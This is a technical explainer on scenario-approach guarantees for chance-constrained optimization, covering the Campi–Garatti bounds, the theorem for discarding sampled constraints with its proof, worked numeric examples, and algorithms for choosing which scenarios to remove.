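# Scenario-approach safety guarantees when the optimizer chooses which sampled scenarios to violate

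## Chance constraints, sampled scenarios and the guarantee when none is dropped

The scenario approach uses a sample of possible situations to choose a decision under uncertainty. The decision may be the settings of a controller, a production plan or the width of a prediction band, and the uncertain situation may be a disturbance, a cold winter or the next data point. The designer collects N examples of the situation and computes the best decision that works in all of them. A theorem then limits the share of unseen situations in which that decision fails. In a common variant, the optimizer may ignore some of the examples, and it picks the ones that stand in the way of a better result. It is harder to determine what guarantee remains after this selection, and the answer builds on the case where the optimizer has to respect every example.

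### Chance constraints

The practice of including a tolerated probability of failure in an optimization problem began with work on heating oil. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later recalled how the idea arose in that work, which was for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The first model was a game against nature, and its solution unrealistically treated the weather as a malevolent opponent who could see the future. The company also could not keep its policy of always meeting all demand, because in some winters demand would exceed what it could supply, as had already happened several times. The planners therefore wanted to state a policy that holds almost all of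 the time, and they called the result a chance constraint.

In today's notation, x is the decision, a vector of d numbers, and δ is a scenario, one instance of the uncertain situation, which occurs according to a probability distribution P. Each δ comes with a set X_δ of decisions that work when δ happens. The violation probability of a decision is

V(x) = P{δ : x is not in X_δ},

that is, the probability that a fresh scenario breaks the constraint at x. The chance-constrained problem is to minimize the cost of x subject to V(x) ≤ ε. The number ε is the risk level, the largest violation probability that the user permits. If a decision has to meet several requirements at once, a scenario counts as a violation as soon as one of them fails. This joint form came after the heating-oil paper, which limited the risk of each requirement separately. Campi and Garatti, in *A Sampling-and-Discarding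 Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, trace it to Miller and Wagner in the 1960s and the general theory to Prékopa.

The running example is a one-dimensional problem from the same paper that can be solved by hand, which is to minimize x subject to x ≥ δ, with δ uniform on [0,1]. Here x can be read as a stock level and δ as demand. The stock fails whenever demand exceeds it, so V(x) = 1 − x. A planner who wants to cover every possible demand must choose x = 1, but one who accepts ε = 0.2 can choose x = 0.8.

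Here the tolerance saves a fifth of the stock, but it can save far more. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) construct a problem in which the constraint is x ≥ 1,000,000 for one millionth of the situations and x ≥ 0 for all the others. The smallest x that works in every situation is 1,000,000, but any permitted risk above one in a million lowers it to zero. Even a small ε can therefore change the solution greatly, so the user ought to know which situations the saving comes from.

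Chance-constrained problems are hard to solve exactly for two reasons. First, a decision may fail on any set of situations with total probability up to ε, and different decisions can fail on different sets. The permitted decisions therefore form a union of many pieces, which need not be convex even if every X_δ is. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and solvers depend heavily on this property.) Second, checking V(x) ≤ ε requires P, which the user often does not know.

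### The scenario program and its two probabilities

Calafiore and Campi proposed to replace the limit on V(x) by a finite list of ordinary constraints. Draw N scenarios δ₁, …, δ_N independently from P, and solve

minimize the cost of x subject to x ∈ X_δᵢ for i = 1, …, N.

This is the scenario program, and x_N denotes its solution. Standard software can solve it when the sets are convex. The distribution P does not appear in the program, so the scenarios can be observations from a process that nobody has modelled. The number of scenarios need not grow with the number of uncertain quantities, whereas the number of points in a regular grid over the possible situations grows exponentially with it.

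In the running example the solution is the largest of the N sampled demands. It cannot be trusted to satisfy V(x_N) ≤ ε every time, because the sample is random and an unlucky one may contain only low demands. A guarantee about x_N therefore needs a second probability, and the standard form is

P^N{V(x_N) > ε} ≤ β,

where P^N is the probability over the draw of all N scenarios and β is the confidence parameter.

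The risk level ε concerns a new δ that arrives after the decision is made, while the confidence parameter β concerns the random draw of the sample used to make that decision. *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes a "bad set" of possible samples, which has probability at most β. A sample in this set does not represent the situations it came from (in an extreme case, the same constraint is drawn N times), and the resulting decision may fail with probability far above ε. For samples outside the bad set, V(x_N) ≤ ε holds.

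In the running example with N = 15 and ε = 0.2, the certificate "V(x_N) ≤ 0.2" is false when all fifteen sampled demands lie below 0.8, which has probability exactly 0.8^15, or about 0.035. If the largest demand is 0.7, for example, the stock fails in 30% of future situations, and a user who does not know P cannot tell this from the data. The remaining 96.5% is the probability that the procedure of drawing a sample and choosing the stock produces a decision that meets the limit. It does not apply to a particular decision, because once the sample is drawn, V(x_N) is a fixed number that either exceeds 0.2 or does not.

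The chance that the decision fails in the next scenario, averaged over samples as well, is at most ε + β, but this sum hides a difference between the two kinds of failure. A failure within ε affects a single use of the decision, whereas a failure of the β kind affects every later use, because all of them depend on the same unlucky sample. The difference matters a good deal for a design that goes into a million devices, and it is a reason to make β very small.

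### Why a fitted decision needs its own theorem

If a decision x is fixed before sampling and V(x) > ε, it passes each scenario with probability below 1 − ε. The scenarios are independent, so it passes all N with probability below (1 − ε)^N. An ordinary acceptance test works this way. With ε = 0.01, any fixed decision with V(x) > 0.01 has a probability below 10^−5 of passing all 1,146 scenarios in a test.

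The scenario solution also passes all N scenarios, but it does so by construction, however large V(x_N) is, so the pass alone gives no information about V(x_N). The bound (1 − ε)^N limits the probability that a bad decision fixed before sampling passes. The optimizer picks x after seeing the sample, so the relevant probability is that some bad decision passes and also has the lowest objective value among those that pass. With enough freedom in the choice of x, this probability can be one. For example, if a decision could be any finite list of situations to prepare for, the optimizer could list exactly the N sampled ones. That decision would pass all N scenarios but fail with probability one on a fresh draw from a continuous distribution.

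The running example hides the problem, because there the failure probability of the fitted decision is (1 − ε)^N, the same as for a fixed one. With a single variable, the bad decisions all lie on one side of x = 0.8, and the optimizer can end up among them only if every scenario falls below that one fixed value. A second variable is enough to break the agreement. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, work out the shortest interval [x, y] that contains N points drawn uniformly from [0,1]. A bad interval can now miss its 20% at the left end, at the right end or partly at both, and the optimizer will return whichever one the sample allows. The probability of V > ε becomes

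(1 − ε)^N + N ε (1 − ε)^(N−1),

which for N = 15 and ε = 0.2 is about 0.167. Anyone who applied the argument for fixed decisions would report 0.035, and would be wrong by a factor of nearly five.

A user can avoid the difficulty by testing x_N on new scenarios, because x_N is a fixed decision with respect to those. Calafiore and Campi describe this check, and their formula (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 61,000 new scenarios to estimate V(x_N) to within 0.01 with confidence parameter 10^−5. This is often practical when a computer generates the scenarios, since no optimization is involved, but not when each scenario is a patient or a flood. The appeal of scenario theory is that it certifies the decision from the same data that produced it, without setting any aside for testing. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) still present this as the theory's central promise in *Scen-Opt*,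 an open-source toolbox for such problems.

### The theorem of 2008

The guarantee improved in steps. Calafiore and Campi's result of 2005 limited the average violation probability. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, brought the method to control engineering with an explicit bound on the number of samples. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the bound that no further work can improve without extra assumptions. For every convex problem with d decision variables,

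P^N{V(x_N) > ε} ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N,i) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of the N scenarios land in a fixed set of probability ε. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the running example, and for d = 2 it is the interval formula above. The optimizer's freedom to fit enters through d and nothing else. Neither the shape of the constraints nor the distribution P makes any difference to the bound.

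The proof relies on support constraints, which are sampled constraints whose removal changes the optimal solution. In the running example, only the largest demand gives a support constraint; removing the other fourteen would leave x_N unchanged. A convex problem has at most d support constraints. When it has exactly d with probability one, Campi and Garatti call it fully supported, and for such problems the bound is an equality.

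For the fully supported case the argument is short enough to follow. Take any d of the N scenarios, solve the problem with those alone, and let α be the violation probability of the result. The other N − d scenarios played no part in that solution, so with respect to them it is a decision fixed in advance, and it passes them all with probability (1 − α)^(N−d). If it does pass, adding them back changes nothing, and the chosen d are the support constraints of the whole problem. With probability one this happens for exactly one group of d, and there are C(N,d) groups, all equally likely. Hence

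C(N,d) · E[(1 − α)^(N−d)] = 1 for every N ≥ d.

This is a long list of conditions on the distribution of α, and only one distribution meets them all: P(α ≤ a) = a^d. (In the running example a single uniform demand gives α = 1 − δ, which is uniform, as the formula with d = 1 predicts.) To find the probability of a false certificate, count only the cases with α > ε:

P^N{V(x_N) > ε} = C(N,d) ∫ (1 − α)^(N−d) · d·α^(d−1) dα, from α = ε to 1,

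and repeated integration by parts turns the integral into the binomial sum.

The reasoning for fixed decisions still holds, but only for the scenarios that did not shape the decision. Nobody knows beforehand which d scenarios will shape it, so the calculation has to cover every possible group of d. The bound used before 2008 did this crudely, by adding up the worst case over all groups, which gave C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). Campi and Garatti compare this bound with the newer formula on the strip of least vertical width that contains 1,650 points in the plane. The strip has three parameters (slope, height and width). By the newer formula, the probability that it contains less than 99% of the distribution is about 10^−5, and this figure is exact because the problem is fully supported. The older bound on the same probability is 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

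When a problem has fewer than d support constraints, the probability of a false certificate can be lower than the formula gives, but never higher. For example, the smallest disk around the same points also has three parameters, but sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine it. To prove this, Campi and Garatti surround the solution with a ball that grows until it touches d constraints, then apply the earlier argument to the ball. In degenerate cases, where constraints coincide, they add a small random shift and let it shrink to zero.

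If a smaller limit h on the number of support constraints is known, it can replace d in the formula. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach*, use this to schedule power stations. In a single period, only the scenario with the largest shortfall between forecast and actual net demand can be a support constraint, however many generators there are. The problem has many variables and behaves like the running example.

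### Why convexity caps the support constraints at d

The cap makes the theorem usable because it lets the user compute β before seeing any data. Calafiore and Campi prove the cap by contradiction. If a convex problem in d variables had d + 1 support constraints, removing the k-th would give a solution with a lower objective value that satisfies every constraint except the k-th. A plane on which the objective is slightly below the original optimum would then cut the line segments from the original solution to each of these d + 1 new solutions. The d + 1 intersection points would lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions, and by convexity the k-th point would satisfy every constraint except possibly the k-th.

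By Radon's theorem, so many points in so few dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. (Calafiore and Campi reach the same result by a step-by-step construction.) The shared point satisfies all the constraints belonging to the second group because it lies in the hull of the first, and by the same argument it satisfies all those belonging to the first. It therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than the optimum, which is impossible.

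Geng and Xie examined the proofs and concluded that they use convexity only to bound the number of support constraints. For non-convex problems, the question is therefore whether some other bound on that number exists.

### How many scenarios, and how much slack

The support constraints also give the average violation probability, by an argument that needs no integrals. Imagine N + 1 scenarios. Leave out each in turn, solve the problem with the remaining N, and check whether the solution violates the one left out. That can happen only if the one left out is a support constraint of the full problem, and at most d of them are. Since any of the N + 1 could equally well have been the fresh one,

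E[V(x_N)] ≤ d/(N + 1),

with equality for fully supported problems.

In 2005 Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality to turn this average into a certificate, which is valid but loose. For ε = 0.01, β = 10^−5 and d = 10, it requires a hundred million scenarios. The crude union bound over groups reduces this to 8,675, and the 2008 theorem to 2,942. The reductions come from tighter proofs about the same solution, whose reliability did not change.

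An explicit formula that is slightly weaker than the theorem shows what drives the number. According to Campi and colleagues it is enough to take

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

The required sample size N depends on the confidence parameter β only through a logarithm. In their example of a controller with d = 3 and ε = 0.01, β = 10^−10 gives N = 5,206 and β = 10^−20 gives N = 9,811, so the allowed probability of a bad sample falls by a factor of ten billion for less than twice the data. Reducing the risk level ε takes far more data, since dividing ε by ten multiplies N by ten. Recent work uses the bound in much this form. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) adopts it for controllers designed from measured data and also notes that β can be made much smaller with relatively few extra samples. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) solves the formula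 for ε instead, which gives a certified risk of (2/T)(d + ln(1/β)) after T observations.

A small β worsens performance, though. In the running example with fifteen scenarios, the average violation probability is 1/16, or 0.0625, although the user permitted 0.2. The average stock is 0.9375, although 0.8 would have been enough. More data strengthens the guarantee but makes the decision more conservative, because the largest of N demands approaches 1 as N grows. Because of this unused risk, Campi and Garatti went on to let the optimizer discard scenarios.

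### What the guarantee assumes

The literature calls these results distribution-free, and Romao and colleagues explain that this means P is fixed but may be unknown. The results still rely on assumptions about the data.

The scenarios must be independent because the proof multiplies N − d separate chances of passing. If the fifteen demands in the running example were copies of a single draw, the certificate would fail with probability 0.8 instead of 0.035. Real records can come close to this, for instance when they cover consecutive hours of the same storm.

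The scenarios also have to come from the distribution the decision will later face. Calafiore and Campi note that P is used both to draw the sample and to measure violations. If demand became uniform on [0,2] after the sampling, every stock computed from the old data would fail at least half of the time, whatever the certificate's ε and β. They add that P sometimes expresses only the relative importance a designer attaches to different situations. V(x) is then a weighted share of the situations and should not be read as a frequency of failure.

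Finally, the problem must be convex, and it must be fixed before anyone looks at the scenarios. (The solution must also exist and be unique, but a tie-breaking rule resolves most of the difficulty with these conditions.) The number d counts the variables that the optimizer adjusts to the data. If a designer fits a straight strip to the 1,650 points, dislikes the result, tries a curved one and keeps whichever is narrower, the choice of shape also depends on the data. Since d = 3 does not count that choice, the figure of 10^−5 no longer applies to the chosen strip.

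## The discarding theorem and why it holds for any removal rule

With fifteen scenarios and no discards, the planner in the running example permits a 20% risk of running out, but the average risk is only about 6%. Campi and Garatti use the same example to show how discarding scenarios can bring the average closer to the limit. If the planner collects 552 demands, ignores the 93 largest and stocks the 94th largest, the certificate V ≤ 0.2 is still false with probability about 0.035. But the average violation probability rises to 94/553, or 0.17, and the average stock falls from 0.94 to 0.83.

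The 2008 theorem does not hold with N − k in place of N, even though the final decision satisfies N − k scenarios, because those scenarios are not an independent sample. Suppose a planner samples fifteen demands, drops the two largest, and stocks enough to cover the remaining thirteen. The stock is below 0.8 whenever at most two of the fifteen demands exceed 0.8, so the probability of a false certificate is 0.398. Treating the thirteen as an independent sample, when the planner kept them because they were low, would give 0.8^13, or 0.055, about a seventh of the correct value.

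### The theorem

A removal rule is any procedure that looks at the N scenarios and selects k of them to ignore. Let x_{N,k} be the solution of the scenario program with the other N − k constraints. Theorem 2.1 in the 2011 paper by Campi and Garatti on sampling and discarding gives the condition that N, k, ε and β have to meet. If

C(k+d−1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

then V(x_{N,k}) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − β. The result holds for every convex problem with d variables, every distribution P and every removal rule, under two assumptions about the problem and the discards that come up below. An early preprint of the work, *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization*, already stressed that the guarantee does not depend on the removal algorithm.

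The sum is the same as in the 2008 theorem, with k + d in place of d, and without discards the whole condition reduces to that theorem. Each discard adds one term to the sum, as an extra decision variable would, and also increases the combinatorial factor in front unless d = 1. The running example has d = 1, so the factor is always one, and for N = 15, k = 2 and ε = 0.2 the left-hand side is 0.398, the exact probability found above.

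Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, proved the same bound independently and learned of Campi and Garatti's derivation only after submitting his own. The two versions differ in what they assume. Campi and Garatti require that every problem with finitely many constraints has a unique solution and a feasible set with a nonempty interior. Calafiore objects that this excludes all but quite specialised problems. For instance, a linear program with two variables and five constraints may have a solution even though some pair of its constraints, taken alone, lets the objective improve without limit. Gaussian uncertainty causes a related difficulty, since an extreme draw can leave no feasible decision. Campi and Garatti reply in effect that the assumption suits most problems of practical interest, particularly those that minimize a worst-case cost, because a large enough cost level satisfies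 any finite list of constraints in those problems.

Calafiore's version permits infeasible samples, but its bound must use d + 1 in place of d, because an infeasible convex problem can have d + 1 support constraints. He shows with a small example that this is necessary even when k = 0. Suppose we minimize a single number x, and each scenario requires either x ≥ 1 or −2 ≤ x ≤ −1, with probability one half each. Two draws conflict half of the time. Otherwise a solution exists, and it fails on the next scenario with probability 0.5. The probability that a solution exists and has V > 0.4 is therefore 0.5, which exceeds the bound of 0.36 given by d = 1. Using d + 1 = 2 raises the bound to 0.84, which is valid.

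### Every discarded scenario must be violated

The theorem holds for every removal rule, provided that, with probability one, the final solution violates all k scenarios the rule removed. Romao and colleagues stress that the theorem therefore does not permit arbitrary discarding, although it is often described as if it did. In the running example, a rule that removes the k lowest demands does not qualify, because the stock covers those demands anyway.

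An optimizer that discards the k scenarios whose removal lowers its objective the most will normally meet this condition, because its final solution will violate all k. Suppose the solution satisfied one of the discarded scenarios. It would stay optimal if that scenario were restored, since it was optimal without the scenario and is still feasible with it. The optimizer could then discard a support constraint instead and lower the objective further.

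When a rule removes constraints step by step, the final solution may satisfy some of the constraints it removed. Removing a support constraint leads to a better solution, which must violate that constraint because otherwise it would have been feasible before the removal. Later removals may move the solution back, though. For example, a strip fitted around points in the plane may tilt after the fifth removal and again cover a point dropped at the second. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes the discards as active constraints whose removal improves the solution. This is slightly weaker than what the theorem needs, since a constraint can be active when the rule removes it and satisfied at the end. The difference does not affect the paper's own comparison, where the rule removes the k largest values of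 a single score and the final threshold lies below all of them.

After the last removal, the algorithm checks whether the final solution violates each discarded scenario, which requires no new data and no knowledge of P. If the solution satisfies some of them, the algorithm can remove other constraints instead, until it has removed k that the solution violates. Picallo and Dörfler (2019) take this approach in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, following Campi and Garatti.

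A user could also put back the discarded scenarios that the solution satisfies, leaving only the j < k that it violates. The solution stays the same, but j depends on the sample, so the theorem for a fixed number of discards no longer applies directly. The union argument in the proof below still works if the user adds up the bounds for 0, 1, …, k discards. When k is large, this weakens the guarantee only slightly. For N = 2,000, d = 5, k = 90 and ε = 0.097, the sum of all 91 bounds is less than twice the bound for 90 discards.

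Ties can make the condition impossible to meet. If demand comes in whole barrels and the two largest demands are equal, dropping one of them does not change the stock, so no removal rule can produce a solution that violates exactly one scenario. Campi and Garatti therefore require the condition only with probability one, which allows exceptions of probability zero, such as ties under a continuous distribution, but not ties that occur with positive probability.

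### The proof

The difficulty is that the rule chooses the discards after seeing the sample. Campi and Garatti first take the choice away. Fix a set I of k indices in advance, for example the first k scenarios, and solve the problem with the other N − k constraints. Call the solution x_I and its violation probability v. Since the k removed scenarios played no part in computing x_I, it violates each of them with probability v, independently, and hence

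P(x_I violates all k removed scenarios | V(x_I) = v) = v^k.

This step requires the decision to violate every removed scenario. For a fixed I, the removed scenarios act as a small test set, and a decision with a moderate violation probability rarely violates all of them.

The next ingredient is the distribution of v itself. Since x_I solves an ordinary scenario program with N − k independent scenarios, the 2008 theorem applies to it. In the fully supported case v has the density

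d · C(N−k, d) · v^(d−1) (1 − v)^(N−k−d).

In other convex problems v tends to be smaller. As v^k increases with v, using the fully supported density can only enlarge the result. So the probability that x_I violates all k removed scenarios and also has V(x_I) > ε is at most

∫ v^k · d · C(N−k, d) · v^(d−1) (1 − v)^(N−k−d) dv, from v = ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this into a binomial sum with a constant in front:

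[d · C(N−k, d) / ((k+d) · C(N, k+d))] · Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

Any removal rule ends with some set I of k removed scenarios and a final solution x_I, which by assumption violates all k of them. If the violation probability of x_I exceeds ε, then the event just bounded has occurred for at least one I. There are C(N,k) possible sets, and the same bound applies to each, so the probability of a false certificate is at most C(N,k) times the expression above. The factorials cancel and leave C(k+d−1, k) in front of the sum, which proves the theorem.

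In the example with fifteen demands and two discards, the integral of v² · 13(1 − v)^12 from 0.2 to 1 is about 0.0038 for one fixed pair of demands. Multiplying by the 105 possible pairs gives 0.398 again. Without the factor v², each pair would contribute the naive 0.055, and the total would be 5.8, which is useless as a limit on a probability. There are many possible sets to discard, but the proof offsets their number with the small probability that the decision made without a given set fails on every scenario in it.

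Adding the probabilities is exact here because only one pair can be the two largest demands, so the events do not overlap. With more variables, a single sample may have several sets of k scenarios that a suitable solution would violate, and adding the probabilities counts that sample more than once. It is a separate question whether the combinatorial factor is needed or only results from this double counting.

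Calafiore fixes the d support constraints and the k discarded scenarios, and lets α be the violation probability of the solution that the d constraints determine. This solution must satisfy the other N − k − d scenarios and violate all k discarded ones, which has probability (1 − α)^(N−k−d) α^k. Integrating over α and summing over the possible groups of scenarios leads to the same formula. Calafiore assumes that the removal rule ignores the order in which the scenarios arrived. Campi and Garatti do not need this assumption because their sum already includes every set I, so their theorem also covers a rule that prefers to drop, say, the oldest records.

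### Why a cleverer solver cannot break the bound

A level-k solution satisfies N − k scenarios and violates exactly the k removed ones. The proof bounds the probability that the sample has at least one level-k solution with V > ε. Whether this happens depends on the sample, the constraints and P, but not on the removal rule. If it does not happen, every level-k solution has V ≤ ε, so the solver can return any of them.

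The discarding theorem is much stronger than a guarantee for one algorithm. A statistician who tests many hypotheses and reports the best one has to correct for all the tests, including the unreported ones. The theorem likewise accounts for all C(N,k) sets of discards, most of which no algorithm will ever examine. A user can therefore replace a quick heuristic with an exhaustive search, or remove scenarios by hand after looking at a plot, without changing β. Even a designer who knew P fully and deliberately picked the level-k solution with the largest violation probability could not make the certificate false more often than the theorem allows.

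It also follows that the user does not have to solve the removal problem well. Finding the best k scenarios to drop is a mixed-integer problem that may be hard to solve numerically (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013, *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*). A poor choice gives a worse objective value, but the certificate remains valid.

A better solver may well return a decision with a higher violation probability than a weaker one would on the same data. The theorem only guarantees that this probability stays below ε, except on the bad samples. The guarantee covers only the choice of discards, so the problem itself must still be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

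More recent theory has not replaced this worst-case argument. Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, derives exact distributions of the violation probability for procedures in which the discarded scenarios are needed to reconstruct the decision. The running example meets this condition, since the k largest demands and the next one fix the stock. For general rules, which ensure only that the final solution violates the removed scenarios, he still refers to the specialised discarding bounds or to conservative bounds based on compression.

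### A strip around 2,000 points

Campi and Garatti demonstrate the trade-off between performance and risk on a regression problem. The data are 2,000 independent points (u, y) from an unknown distribution. The task is to find a cubic polynomial and a strip around it that contains the points and has the smallest possible vertical width. For a new u, the strip gives an interval in which to expect y. The polynomial has four coefficients and the width is a fifth variable, so d = 5. Each point is a scenario, and the violation probability is the probability that a new point falls outside the strip.

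They first fitted the strip to all the points and then removed points greedily, up to 90 of them. For each k they solved the theorem's condition for ε with β = 10^−10:

| Points removed (k) | Strip width | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 3.90 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 3.46 | 0.051 |
| 40 | 3.08 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 2.84 | 0.068 |
| 60 | 2.54 | 0.075 |
| 70 | 2.36 | 0.083 |
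| 80 | 2.14 | 0.090 |
| 90 | 2.06 | 0.097 |

Removing 90 points makes the strip about two thirds narrower, and the certified risk rises from 1.7% to 9.7%. The first ten removals account for a large part of the gain. They cut the width by 29% and add 1.4 percentage points to the certified risk. The last ten cut it by less than 4% and add 0.7 points. A user who wants a tight prediction might stop at 60 or 80, depending on how much a missed point costs. (Choosing among the rows after seeing the widths is itself a use of the data; adding up the ten values of β covers it here, at a total of 10^−9.)

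The widths depend on these points and on the greedy rule, and a better removal algorithm could have made them smaller. The certified risk ε depends only on N, k, d and β, so the user could have computed the last column before collecting any data.

The certified risk is also well above the share of points that the strip leaves out. At k = 90, the certified risk is 9.7% and that share is 4.5%. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because the share of sampled points outside a strip fluctuates around the true probability even when the strip is fixed in advance, and β = 10^−10 allows the bound only a tiny probability of failing. The rest of the gap allows for fitting five variables and choosing which points to discard.

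### How many scenarios a user may discard

In practice N is often given, the user sets ε and β, and the remaining unknown is the largest permitted k. A computer can find it by trying values of k in the theorem's condition. Campi and Garatti also derive an explicit formula. For εN ≥ k + d − 1, a Chernoff bound (a standard exponential limit on the tail of a binomial distribution) gives

Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ exp(−(εN − k − d + 1)² / (2εN)),

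and the combinatorial factor is at most (εN)^(d−1). Requiring the product of the two to be at most β and solving for k yields

k ≤ εN − d + 1 − √(2εN · ln((εN)^(d−1)/β)).

The leading term εN is the average number of scenarios that would fall in a fixed set of probability ε. The number of discards must stay below εN by a margin that grows roughly like the square root of N and also increases with the number of variables. For N = 2,000, d = 5, ε = 0.1 and β = 10^−10, the margin is 137, so the formula allows 63 discards. The formula is conservative, since the regression table lists 90 discards with a guarantee even at ε = 0.097. With d = 1 and the other values unchanged, the formula allows 104.

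Dietrich and colleagues use both the theorem and this formula to estimate reachable sets from sampled trajectories. A reachable set is the set of states a system may enter over a given period. A smaller estimate is more informative, but it must contain all but a share ε of future trajectories. They give the formula as a convenient limit on k and note that the original condition has no closed-form solution but is easy to solve numerically.

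Calafiore computed the largest k numerically for a range of sample sizes. For d = 5, ε = 0.1 and β = 10^−9, his values are as follows, with the share of the sample that they represent:

| Scenarios (N) | Largest permitted k | k/N |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | – |
| 500 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 96 | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 322 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 735 | 7.4% |
| 40,000 | 3,426 | 8.6% |

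With 200 scenarios, the user cannot certify a 10% risk at this confidence even without discarding anything. With more scenarios, the share the user may discard rises slowly towards 10%. The explicit formula confirms this limit, because after division by N every term except ε vanishes as N grows. In large samples, the user may therefore discard nearly the full share ε, so covering every removal rule reduces the permitted share only slightly.

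When the user can choose N, Calafiore offers a simpler condition, which for k > 0 is

N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + (4/ε)(k + d − 1).

The formula clearly shows that N must grow in proportion to k. However, the simplification introduces a factor of 4, so a user who relies on the formula never discards more than a fraction ε/4 of the scenarios. For d = 5, k = 20, ε = 0.1 and β = 10^−9, the formula requires 1,375 scenarios, while solving the original condition numerically gives 782.

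## How algorithms pick the scenarios to drop, and how much of the permitted risk they use

The certificate holds for any removal rule whose final solution violates every discarded scenario, so a user can choose a rule by how much it improves the objective and how long it takes to run. An exact search finds the k scenarios whose removal improves the objective most, but it may run for hours. Faster rules usually improve it less.

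### The exact problem

An exact search treats each discard as a yes-or-no variable. Suppose that scenario δᵢ requires g(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0. For each of the N scenarios the solver adds a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if it drops the scenario and 0 if it keeps it, and then solves

minimize the cost of x subject to g(x, δᵢ) ≤ M·zᵢ for i = 1, …, N, and z₁ + … + z_N ≤ k.

The constant M is so large that the constraint has no effect when zᵢ = 1. This is a mixed-integer program because x can vary continuously while each zᵢ must be 0 or 1. *Tight and Compact Sample Average Approximation for Joint Chance-constrained Problems* (2022) uses this form to schedule power flows. The method is often called sample average approximation because it replaces the true probability of violation with the share of sampled scenarios that are violated.

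For the strip around 2,000 points with 90 discards, there are about 10^158 possible sets of discards, too many to try. Convex problems allow a shorter search because at most d scenarios determine the solution (apart from degenerate cases). For the strip, it would be enough to solve the problem for every group of up to five points and count how many of the other points each solution violates, but there are still about 2.7 × 10^14 such groups.

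Solvers use branch and bound instead. They first let every zᵢ take fractional values, which turns the program into an easy convex one and gives a lower bound on the cost. They then split the problem into the cases zᵢ = 0 and zᵢ = 1, and drop a case once its bound is worse than the cost of a solution already found. This works well only if the bounds are close to the true cost, and a large M loosens them. In the running example, suppose the fifteen demands are 1/16, 2/16, …, 15/16 and the planner may drop two. The lowest possible stock is 13/16, or 0.81. With M = 1 and fractional zᵢ, the solver can relax many constraints a little, so its bound is only 0.47. With M = 4 the bound is zero, which gives no information. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that large constants can also cause numerical trouble.

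Much recent work therefore aims to shrink the problem before the main search begins. Van Dessel and Glineur (2025), in *Presolve techniques for quasi-convex chance constraints with finite-support low-dimensional uncertainty*, consider where to build a heliport. It should be as close as possible to a hospital, and all but a share τ of the population must live within a given distance of the heliport. Each place of residence is a scenario. A heliport close enough to several places is also close enough to every place between them. Some places lie between the served places in every selection that meets the population requirement, so the algorithm can mark them as kept. It also solves the problem for each place alone. If the resulting heliport is farther from the hospital than in a known solution of the whole problem, the optimal solution has to drop that place. For the undecided scenarios, the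 algorithm computes smaller values of M.

Van Dessel and Glineur tested this on five random instances per setting. With two-dimensional locations and τ = 15%, the solver finished all five in 157 seconds on average with the preparation, and none within 500 seconds without it. With three-dimensional locations, it finished four of five at τ = 5% and three of five at τ = 15% with the preparation, and none within 720 seconds without it. The geometric checks are efficient only when the uncertainty has two or three dimensions, so they would not help if each scenario were a week of hourly weather.

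Outside such special cases, exact removal remains slow. Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, let a leading commercial solver run for up to an hour on each problem with 1,000 scenarios. On knapsack problems, where the goal is to choose the most profitable items within random capacity limits, the solver ran for an average of 3,588 seconds with 50 items and the full 3,600 with 100. The yes-or-no choice on each item adds to the difficulty.

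### Greedy, multiplier and batch removal

Greedy removal starts from the solution that satisfies all N scenarios. Only removing a support constraint can improve this solution, so the algorithm temporarily removes each one in turn and solves the problem without it. It then permanently deletes the constraint whose removal lowers the cost most. It repeats these steps with the support constraints of each new solution until it has deleted k scenarios. Campi and Garatti used this rule for the strip.

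The greedy rule can miss the best choice because it compares only single deletions. For example, the task might be to find the shortest interval that contains all but two of the points 0, 0.02, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 1. Deleting the leftmost point shortens the interval by 0.02 and deleting the rightmost shortens it by 0.10, so the greedy rule deletes the rightmost. It then deletes 0.90, which leaves an interval of length 0.85. The best choice is to delete 0 and 0.02, which leaves an interval of length 0.60. The greedy rule misses this because when two outliers lie close together, deleting only one of them barely shortens the interval. Campi and Garatti suggest deleting the best group of p scenarios at each step, with p much smaller than k. Groups of two would solve this example, but the number of groups to try rises quickly with p.

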